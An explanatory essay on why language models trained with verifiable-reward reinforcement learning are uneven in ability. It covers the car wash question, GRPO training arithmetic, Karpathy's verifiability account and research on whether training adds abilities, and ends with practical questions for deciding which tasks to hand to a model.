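# Where models trained with reinforcement learning are reliable, where they fail, and how to split tasks accordingly

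## What it means for a model's abilities to be uneven

Developers train large language models on a very large body of writing and, in recent models, also on tasks that a computer can mark. The strongest models write software, work on open problems in mathematics and answer everyday questions, but skill at one kind of work is a poor guide to skill at another. Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence. It matters most to people deciding whether to give a model a particular job, because a model that manages the hard part may still fail at the easy part, which we wouldn't usually expect of a colleague.

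A question about a car wash became the stock example of uneven abilities in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a user of the social network Mastodon, who tried it on four chat assistants. All four answered "walk". Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then put it to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. When each model was called once, 42 answered "walk". When each was called ten times, five answered "drive" every time, 33 never did, and 15 gave both answers. Most of the wrong answers made sensible points about fuel and short distances. Some right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because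 walking burns calories and growing food pollutes, then made the same argument in all ten repeats but concluded "walk" each time.

More than a quarter of people also got the question wrong, which complicates the comparison with models. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose driving. Opper also has a commercial interest in the result, since Wunderlich recommends the company's product as a partial remedy.

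*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) described a very different result from the same month. Kling, who founded the Ladybird web browser project, used two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine into the programming language Rust. The translation came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, instead of the several months he would have needed by hand. He required the new code to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the old, and it did, with no new failures in more than 65,000 tests. Kling decided what to translate and in what order, and he steered the tools with hundreds of small prompts.

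Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, asked how Claude Opus 4.7 can restructure a hundred-thousand-line code base and still tell him to walk to the car wash (quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). Wunderlich had found that the earlier Opus 4.6 answered correctly ten times out of ten. A difference in wording or settings may explain the different results, but one question is weak evidence in any case. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test of 1,145 requests that bury an impossible premise under numbers, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, identifying the problem and declining to carry on in 54.8% of cases. Eight models did so in fewer than 30%. The weakness is real and fairly general, but the percentages don't estimate how often a user would run into it, because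 Wu and colleagues deliberately kept items that a strong model had failed.

### Success rate as a surface

We can picture such a profile by treating a model's success rate as a function of the task's features, such as its domain, its length, the wording of the request, and the tools available. We can call this function a "capability surface", though the phrase has no settled technical meaning. The table shows a small part of one for an imaginary model. All the numbers are invented, and length means the time a skilled person would need.

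| Domain | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing code that has automatic tests | 99% | 93% | 70% |
| Competition mathematics | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| Reviewing contracts | 92% | 75% | 30% |
| Planning errands with an unstated condition | 60% | 45% | 15% |

Success falls along every row as the task gets longer, as it does for people. The differences between domains in the five-minute column are more surprising. If ordinary competent people succeed at 95% of the five-minute tasks in all four domains, the model is slightly better than they are at code and mathematics, slightly worse at contracts and far worse at errands. It is also more likely to finish a whole day's code repair than to plan a five-minute errand correctly. The column's average of 87% overstates the model's success at errands and understates it in the other three domains.

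Jaggedness is the unevenness of a model's abilities compared with the human pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that this comparison is essential. People have uneven skills too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as a human population would count as smooth. So would a model that was better than people by the same margin at everything. Morris and colleagues turn this definition into a numerical index. Even without the index, the definition implies that jaggedness measures how far human intuitions about difficulty will mislead, and that a model can become much more capable without becoming any easier to predict.

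Each cell in the table is an average, so "planning errands" may include questions that the model always gets right and others that it never does. The table would also need another dimension for wording and another for tools. No one could run enough tests to cover every combination, so in practice people test a few and guess the results in between, and most of the risk comes from those guesses.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

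Researchers noticed that machines' abilities were uneven before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation, while perception, which people manage without effort, took a great deal. This observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, concerned broad classes of ability, so someone who knew of it could at least expect a machine to be better at chess than at seeing. The later idea is that abilities also differ between similar tasks within the same line of work, which is harder to predict.

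That version comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment run with the Boston Consulting Group on 758 of its consultants. The frontier is the boundary between tasks where AI help improves a person's work and tasks where it makes the work worse. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side.

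Every consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model available in June 2023), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Of these consultants, 385 worked on 18 tasks about conceiving and developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI. The mean quality score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the introduction.

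The researchers gave the remaining 373 consultants a business problem that combined figures with interviews and was chosen to lie outside the frontier. The correct answer was reached by 84% of those without AI, 71% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. Yet the AI users' answers scored higher for coherence, so a reader judging by the quality of the argument would have trusted the less accurate group.

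The paper circulated from September 2023 and was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026). Its figures are out of date because GPT-4 is now several generations old. It also tested only one task chosen to be unsuitable for the model, so it can't show how much of a consultant's work was unsuitable. But experienced people working in their own field on familiar kinds of task could not tell where the model's abilities ended, and that probably holds for newer models too.

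O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced "jagged intelligence" to a post of 25 July 2024, in which Karpathy called it his own term for models that solve complex mathematics but fail at very simple problems. His example was a leading model that had just wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the consultant study, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. The two phrases differ slightly in meaning, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured people working with a model, while Karpathy was describing the model itself.

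Karpathy contrasted this unevenness with human knowledge and problem-solving abilities, which he wrote are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood (quoted in The Indian Express). According to *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026), one skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in current AI systems. Because people's abilities are correlated, a job interview or an exam can help predict how well someone will do work it didn't cover. A model's test score is a much weaker guide to work outside the test, so separate evidence is needed before applying it there.

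### How developers train a model and put it to work

Two stages of training matter most here. In pretraining, a developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next in the text. By learning to imitate the text, the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

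Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead trains the model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of broken software with a set of tests. The model makes many complete attempts, called rollouts. The checking program, called the verifier, accepts some and rejects the rest, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of steps found in accepted attempts more probable. This training does not require demonstrated solutions, but it does require a verifier, which is one reason it favours some kinds of work over others. The model before this stage is called the base model.

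An agent is a model that acts as well as answers. It might read a file or run a command, then use the result to choose its next step, and it continues until the job is finished or something stops it. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out its actions and keeps any memory. Claude Code and Codex each combine a model with a harness for programming. The context is the text available to the model when it produces its next output, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. A fact about the job can influence the output only if it is in the context or the model learned it in training.

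A success rate always describes a model in a particular harness, because the harness controls the model's tools and context. Morris and colleagues note that tools such as calculators, code generators and search engines could substantially change the performance of both models and people. The same model may therefore have different strengths and weaknesses in two products, and testing it in one harness does not establish how well it will do in another.

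### In and out of distribution

A model's training distribution is the range of tasks and conditions in its training and how often each occurred. A new task is in distribution if it resembles them and out of distribution if it differs from them in some respect. Outsiders can rarely check whether a task is in distribution for a commercial model, because developers do not publish the training data. Bhatia (2026) built a case small enough to inspect completely in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*.

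The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards and solved each one with a conventional algorithm. He wrote every board and its solution as a string of symbols and trained a small language model from scratch to predict the next symbol, using only imitation and no rewards. On 3,000 new random boards, the model reproduced the algorithm's solution move for move 2,996 times, and it solved two of the other four by a different route.

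Bhatia then gave it a board one move away from the solution. The model played a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. The model had assigned more than 97% probability to its first wrong moves, so its probabilities gave no warning of these failures.

Random shuffling rarely produces the boards that people find easiest, those within 20 moves of the solution. The puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements, nearly all of them well scrambled, and only about one in three million is that close to solved. A million random boards would probably include none, so the model had probably never started from one. The 3,000 test boards were also new to the model, but they were in distribution, which shows that novelty alone is not the problem. Gaps are harder to predict from first principles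 in a commercial model, which has been trained on text about almost everything, than in this one, which was trained only on puzzles.

Bhatia can identify the distance from the solution as exactly what changed between success and failure. Calling a task "out of distribution" is not very informative unless we also specify how it differs from the training tasks, because every new task differs in some way and most of the differences are harmless. Suppose a model has trained on repairing Python programs from tidy bug reports. Asking it to review a lease changes the domain, and presenting the same bug in a customer's rambling complaint changes the wording. Giving it an editing tool with unfamiliar command names changes the tools, and asking it to fix fifty connected bugs instead of one makes the task longer. The model might handle the lease but struggle with the editing tool, or the reverse, so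 a good result under one of these shifts is not evidence about the others.

The car wash error is mainly a problem of wording. Wu and colleagues found that models that had failed an item could often supply the relevant common sense once the original framing was removed, so the phrasing had kept them from using what they knew. The models also failed more often when a request contained more numbers. Wunderlich similarly explained the error as a habit of linking short distances with walking, which overrides the purpose of the trip. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since examined the error under controlled conditions in *The Model Says Walk*.

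A model's abilities can be uneven without reinforcement learning. Bhatia's model was trained without it, and so was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Morris and colleagues note that GPT-3 handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. The consultant experiment and the 9.11 error also came before OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model trained with verifiable rewards, released in late 2024. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may increase jaggedness by pushing a model towards specific goals, but they do not test this. The rewards probably improve abilities most where verifiers exist, but models' abilities were uneven before such training.

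## How training decides which tasks become reliable

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves a model most on tasks that it already solves some of the time. The arithmetic of a single training step in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, shows why. The company DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, according to Mroueh (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the workhorse of this kind of training. We use GRPO as an example because developers of closed commercial models rarely publish their algorithms, and any particular closed model may use a different one.

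### One training step

Suppose the task is a mathematics problem whose answer is 5,050. The step has four parts.

1. The model makes a group of separate attempts at the problem, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is 5,050 and 0 if it isn't. For other tasks it might run a piece of code against tests, or check that the output follows a required format.
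3. The algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

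If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. The standard deviation here divides by the number of attempts, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). The sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, would give +1.62 and −0.54.

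Rarer outcomes get more weight. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it has an advantage of +2.65, and each of the seven failures has −0.38. If seven succeed, each success has +0.38, and the one failure has −2.65. Mroueh shows that, in general, for a success rate *p*, a success has an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*) and a failure has −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). The update therefore mostly reinforces the few successes on a hard task and mostly discourages the few failures on an easy one.

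Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, as Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) explain in *Goldilocks RL*. The update therefore reinforces a muddled step if the attempt reaches the correct answer, 5,050, and discourages a sound step if a later slip makes the answer wrong. Training can still work, because sound steps should appear more often in successful attempts and the errors partly cancel over many groups. But the verifier in this example checks only the answer, so the model gets no direct reward for a clear or concise solution.

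Two mechanisms keep any one training step from changing the model too much. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set margin from what it was when the model made the attempts. Many versions also add a penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model.

### Why learning concentrates on tasks the model sometimes solves

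If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero. The computer has generated and marked eight attempts, but their rewards do not change the model.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small mathematics model on 190 problems that it had either solved in all of 512 attempts or failed in all of them. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update, so these problems mainly held the model near its starting point.

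If the attempts are independent and the success rate is *p*, a group of eight is mixed with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1−*p*)⁸. The last column below is the average number of attempts the model must make to produce one mixed group.

| Success rate on the task | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Attempts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | about 104 |
| 10% | 57% | about 14 |
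| 50% | 99% | about 8 |
| 90% | 57% | about 14 |
| 99% | 8% | about 104 |

Mixed groups also differ in their total advantage, ignoring signs. The eight advantages add up to 8.0 for a group with four successes and 5.3 for a group with one. Once we account for how often each kind of group occurs, a task with a 50% success rate gets about 18 times as much total advantage per group as a task with a 1% success rate. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows this gap a little by giving rare successes more weight. Without it, the ratio would be about 25.

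The total advantage limits how much the model changes, but the size of the change also depends on how the successful and failed attempts differ. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for versions of GRPO without the KL penalty, the signal from a group can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. That standard deviation is greatest when half the attempts succeed. Mahrooghi and colleagues derive a similar limit, proportional to √(*p*(1−*p*)), but call their analysis a simplified intuition and not a full theory of training.

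The researchers also tested whether choosing tasks of middling difficulty helps. A second, smaller model learned to predict which questions would give mixed results, and the training favoured those questions. On a collection of more than three million mathematics problems, all five models finished 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO on the same hardware. They needed 28% to 64% fewer training steps to match GRPO's final accuracy. But an earlier method, which predicts the success rate and picks questions near a target difficulty, did worse than ordinary GRPO for four of the five models. Choosing questions of middling difficulty seems to help, but a developer has to identify them well. The researchers tested only small models, with at most seven billion parameters, and trained them only on mathematics.

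Other algorithms spread the learning differently. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one that gives hard tasks more weight. In tests on mazes and school-level word problems, models trained with it found at least one correct solution for a larger share of the training tasks than models trained with GRPO. But a task with no correct attempt still contributes nothing under this algorithm, GRPO or two other common ones. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) lists methods that discard uniform groups, skip questions likely to produce them, or try to extract some signal from them. A commercial developer may use any of these methods, so the ratio of 18 to 1 illustrates the effect and is not an estimate for a real product.

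The tasks that are useful for training change as training goes on. A task that starts at a 10% success rate produces a mixed group more than half the time. If its success rate climbs, the training signal strengthens until about 50% and then fades as failures become rare. Tasks become reliable this way, but the last few failures are slow to remove because at 99% only one group in thirteen contains anything to learn from.

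A model may improve at a task that has never earned it a reward, because training on other tasks changes the same parameters. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) examines problems that go from no successes to some during training. In failed attempts, the model showed more uncertainty near the start on problems it was about to begin solving than on problems that stayed unsolved. Solving these problems may or may not reflect new abilities.

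### Karpathy's account of which tasks get trained

A developer can take this step only for tasks that have a verifier and that it chooses to include. Karpathy uses these two limits as a general explanation of jagged intelligence. The first part of the explanation comes from *Verifiability*, a post that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog on 16 November 2025. In it, Karpathy argues that conventional software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. The important factor is how far a model can practise a task, and practice needs an environment with three properties.

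Reinforcement learning needs an environment that is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). Repairing a program that has tests meets all three conditions, since a computer can restore the broken program, run many repairs at once and test each of them. Negotiating a real lease meets none of them well. The landlord won't restart the negotiation a thousand times, each negotiation takes days, and no program can measure whether the tenant got a good deal.

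Karpathy expects developers to depend on generalisation from other training, or on weaker methods such as imitation, for tasks that models can't practise. He predicts that verifiable tasks such as mathematics and code will progress quickly, perhaps beyond the best human experts. He expects slower progress in creative and strategic work, and in work that combines knowledge of the world with context and common sense. Wei, an AI researcher, similarly argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

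The GRPO arithmetic adds a condition to Karpathy's three properties. Even if an environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable, a model that never succeeds in it learns nothing from it. Efficiency also matters more on harder tasks. At a success rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 1,000 attempts to get one group of eight with both successes and failures. That may be practical when an attempt takes a minute, but probably not when it takes a working day.

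Karpathy added the second part on 20 April 2026, in a conversation at an event in San Francisco run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm (*AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). Much of the conversation was advice for founders. In the edited transcript, he says the pattern is some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care" (Karpathy, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, 2026). Labs build more training environments for work that is worth more money, such as code. Many other tasks could have verifiers, but nobody has put them into the training.

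Karpathy gives the example of chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. He believes the improvement came from a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the pretraining, though some people took it as a sign of general progress. If he is right, the example shows that developers' choices matter, but the improvement came from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. He concludes that users are somewhat at the mercy of what laboratories include in training, and that models come without a manual.

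The same page includes a formula in which a spike in ability roughly equals verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. The formula comes from a summary that Karpathy labels as AI-generated, so the transcript is a better source. It also counts one influence twice, since Karpathy explains that economic value matters because it attracts training attention.

### Does the account hold up?

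On this account, a model should be weaker on the qualities nobody checks, even within a field where it is strong. Karpathy's observations fit that prediction, though they are one expert's anecdotes. A verifier can reward code for passing its tests, and he reports that models' code often works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He suspects that training contains no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. When he asked models to keep simplifying a small program for training language models, they couldn't do it. He also describes an agent that matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although someone may pay with one address and log in with another.

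Kling's browser translation also seems to fit, because a program could compare the old and new output. But Kling and his tools could also use that comparison to catch errors during the job, which would have helped even if the model had never trained on such work. Verifiable tasks generally have this advantage, so success at them doesn't show that training was the cause. A fairer test would withhold the checks while the model works and use them only to grade the result.

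The car wash question is harder to explain with the November version of the account. Wunderlich offered two options, and a program can easily check whether the answer is "drive". The question is resettable, quick to repeat and rewardable, so verifiability can't explain why most models failed it. Wu and colleagues built a whole test from similar traps, so someone could build a training set from them too. With the April version, we can explain the failure by the laboratories having had little reason to train on such questions. That is plausible, but we could give the same explanation for any verifiable task that a model failed.

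The main weakness of explaining a model's results by its training distribution is that, when the training mix is secret, the explanation can fit any result. People often infer what was in the mix from the results themselves. They conclude that a task was inside the distribution if the model succeeds and outside it if the model fails, then use that conclusion to explain the result. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, attributes the car wash failure to a lack of any reinforcement learning signal for the question. Outsiders can't see whether there was one, so the claim only restates the failure in training terms.

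The meaning of "verifiable" can be stretched in the same way. Karpathy said at the Sequoia event that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggested having a council of language models judge writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) attempts to bring verifiable rewards to writing. But The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported that nothing concrete had come of a rumoured OpenAI "universal verifier", which would have extended this training to every field. If a panel of models counts as a verifier, we need to know how good it is. We could measure how often it accepts work that experts reject before looking at how well models trained with it perform, because otherwise any field that improves will look verifiable in hindsight.

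To test the account, we need to establish coverage independently of the model's score. Researchers can do this with models whose training data is public, or with models they train themselves, as Bhatia did with the 15 puzzle. In the clearest experiment, they would take a verifiable task that a model does badly, add it to the training, and compare the gain with the gain on similar tasks left out. If the account is right, the gain on the added task should be large. The account would be weakened if models stayed poor at tasks with accurate verifiers, plenty of training and a reasonable number of early successes. Large gains in fields without verifiers, after training only on mathematics and code, would also count against it, because they would mean that generalisation contributes more than Karpathy allows.

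Verifiability is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Bhatia's model solved nearly all its random boards by imitation alone, and GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic even though arithmetic is easy to verify. Neither result refutes Karpathy's claim, which explicitly leaves room for imitation and generalisation. The uneven abilities of older models like GPT-3 are also consistent with it, because a model can do badly at an easily verified task when nobody has trained it on that task with reinforcement learning.

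In a post of 30 April 2026, Karpathy (2026) wrote that revenue and market size dictate what laboratories put into reinforcement learning, but added that he was "Still not 100% satisfied with this". His caution seems justified. The GRPO arithmetic supports the narrower claim that tasks with a verifier and occasional successes receive a direct training signal. How much other tasks gain from that training and what any particular laboratory chose to include are empirical questions.

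### Questions to ask without access to the training data

A user can still make an informed guess about whether a model trained on a kind of task. The guess is more useful before trying the model, because a later guess tends to match the result the user just saw. These questions use only information that an outsider can get.

- **Could a program mark the result?** A known answer, a set of tests or a fixed format makes training much easier. If two competent people would often disagree about whether the work is good, a developer would have needed a more doubtful verifier, such as another model.
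- **Could a developer repeat the task thousands of times?** Work inside a copy of a file system is easy to restart. Work that depends on a live customer, a laboratory experiment or next year's sales is not, unless someone has built a convincing simulation.
- **Would a weaker model sometimes have succeeded?** An older or smaller model from the same developer gives a rough indication. If its success rate is 10%, twenty attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one success. At 1% the chance is only 18%, so twenty failures don't show that the task was out of reach.
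- **Did the developer have a reason to include it?** A product built for this work, or published scores on a test of it, suggests attention. A large market does too, although it is weaker evidence. Low commercial value doesn't prove that a task was left out, because developers may add one after a failure becomes famous.
- **What would the verifier have missed?** If tests would have passed a slow, insecure or unreadable program, the user should check for speed, security and readability separately.
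- **How does this job differ from the version that a developer would have built?** The user should compare the domain, length, wording and tools separately.

Suppose a company wants to move 200 database reports to a new system. A program can compare the old and new figures, a computer can repeat the work cheaply, and AI companies sell coding tools for jobs of this kind, so there is a good chance that the model trained on something similar. It probably hasn't learned the company's own undocumented naming conventions, though. Most of these conditions don't hold if the company wants the model to decide which customer complaints deserve a director's attention. Past decisions could be used to grade the model's answers, but the developer probably never saw them, and they may reflect one manager's habits instead of good judgement. The company could reasonably start with a small trial of the reports.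 For the complaints, it should assume much less reliability and have a person review every decision until it has results of its own.

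## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones dependable

A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or may succeed only occasionally. We can't tell which from one attempt, and the remedies differ. If a model writes a correct database query in one attempt out of ten, and the user can test whether a query is correct, a couple of dozen attempts will probably produce one. If the model never writes a correct query, more attempts won't help, and the user has to split the task into pieces that the model can do, train the model, or have a person do the work.

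Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacked. Some hold the sharpening view, that training only makes a model dependable at tasks the base model could already do now and then. If this view is correct, more training won't help with a task that the model never gets right.

### Comparing models over many attempts

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

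A hypothetical base model succeeds at each of ten tasks 10% of the time. After training, it succeeds at eight of them 90% of the time and never at the other two. The table gives the average pass@k over the ten tasks.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

The curves cross at 16 attempts. Training has made eight tasks dependable and two impossible, but pass@1 would show only an improvement from 10% to 72%. The trained model is still better for a user who needs a single answer. The base model is better only for someone who can run at least 16 attempts and recognise a right answer, because pass@k counts a task as solved even if only one of 64 attempts is correct.

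Even 1,024 failures in a row don't prove an ability is absent, because a model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts would produce such a run about 60% of the time. In these studies, "absent" means too rare to find in the number of attempts the researchers made.

### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with trained versions on mathematics, and made similar comparisons on programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they were trained from overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

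On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The researchers tried six training algorithms and found only small differences between them.

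Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems. In a collection of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and it had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. On the AIME, the researchers found sound solutions to five of six such problems, after setting aside an ambiguous case.

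Yue and colleagues also tested a model that had learned by imitating worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Its pass@k was clearly higher than its base model's at every *k*. This strengthens their argument because it shows that pass@k can reveal a wider range of abilities when training produces one.

One explanation for the crossing is that problem solving involves planning the steps, executing them and verifying the result, and GRPO mainly improves execution. On this account, the model makes fewer slips in solutions it already knows how to plan, but problems that need an unfamiliar plan remain behind a "coverage wall". Training might still get past the wall if the model explored more widely. Yue and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might do better.

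### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program choosing at random has about a 64% chance of giving the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a language model can probably guess better than that. Pass@k at large *k* may therefore overstate a base model's ability on this kind of test.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up as before when they marked only the answers. But when they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every *k* up to 1,024. Training made less difference on two easier tests, and none on Minerva, which contains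 many physics problems unlike those in the training.

The result depends on the grader, an eight-billion-parameter language model that judged each solution several times. Wen and colleagues checked doubtful cases by hand and agreed with its rejections. The grader could still favour trained models' solutions for their tidier layout. The hand-checked solutions in the study by Yue and colleagues also suggest that base models don't only guess, but those checks covered few AIME problems, so they don't rule out frequent guessing.

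Programming gives a cleaner comparison because a guess rarely passes a set of tests. Wen and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model trained on programming kept a clear lead over its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. Yue and colleagues had found no such lead for the coding models they tested. The two groups tested models trained in different ways, so whether a trained model keeps its lead seems to depend partly on how the developer trains it.

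The length of training may matter too. The ProRL project continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before the models explored properly, and had trained in only one field. ProRL supports the idea that training can add abilities, but also the warning that it can take some away.

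### Building new procedures from known parts

Researchers can't be sure what a commercial base model already knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented names for 25 small functions that change a string of characters. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbours, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts angled quotation marks around each character. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 to the result gives «a»«b». The names give no clue to what the functions do, so a model has to learn each one.

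The researchers first taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model all 25 functions individually. They then hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning on combinations of some of the functions, keeping the others for testing. The reward depended only on whether the final string was correct.

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on longer chains that the model had not trained on, from about 5% to nearly 30% for chains of three and from 1% to 15% for chains of four. More reinforcement learning on single functions had almost no effect on these chains. Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts, was also tested on the same training pairs. It reached 15% accuracy on new pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three, while reinforcement learning reached 64% and 27%.

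On easy problems, which used single functions or pairs, the trained model's pass@k lead shrank with more attempts, as the sharpening view predicts. On harder problems, which used chains of five, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Since both patterns came from the same model, an average over problems of mixed difficulty could hide a new ability.

The model still needed the individual skills before it could combine them. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given whole numbers to reach a target. A model trained to combine string functions failed completely at Countdown without first being taught the puzzle's basic skills. A version with those skills but no reinforcement learning solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions raised that to 35%,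 even though it included no Countdown puzzles. The researchers think random exploration would be an inefficient way to discover the basic skills, but they don't claim that those skills must always come first.

*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar dependence for whole strategies. Supervised training taught some models to reason forwards from a problem, some to reason backwards, and some to do either at random. Reinforcement learning then trained them on harder problems. On one type of problem, backward reasoning improved substantially but forward reasoning did not improve. The model with both strategies succeeded because it could choose between them, and it had learned both before reinforcement learning began. This supports the sharpening view for strategies, although the model also became better at carrying out the useful one.

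Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled the pretraining as well. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar whose rules replace one string with another. The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, a limit that applying one rule at a time would exceed on harder problems. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those difficulty levels within 16 attempts.

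It did so by merging steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in a single step. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so an attempt with an invalid shortcut could also be rewarded. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts because it trained the model to copy every step of successful attempts, including invalid ones. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it discouraged shortcuts that were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

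Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining and found that valid shortcuts became common only if the model had seen long chains of reductions in addition to knowing the individual rules. When it saw the same proportion of reductions but in shorter chains, it learned far fewer shortcuts.

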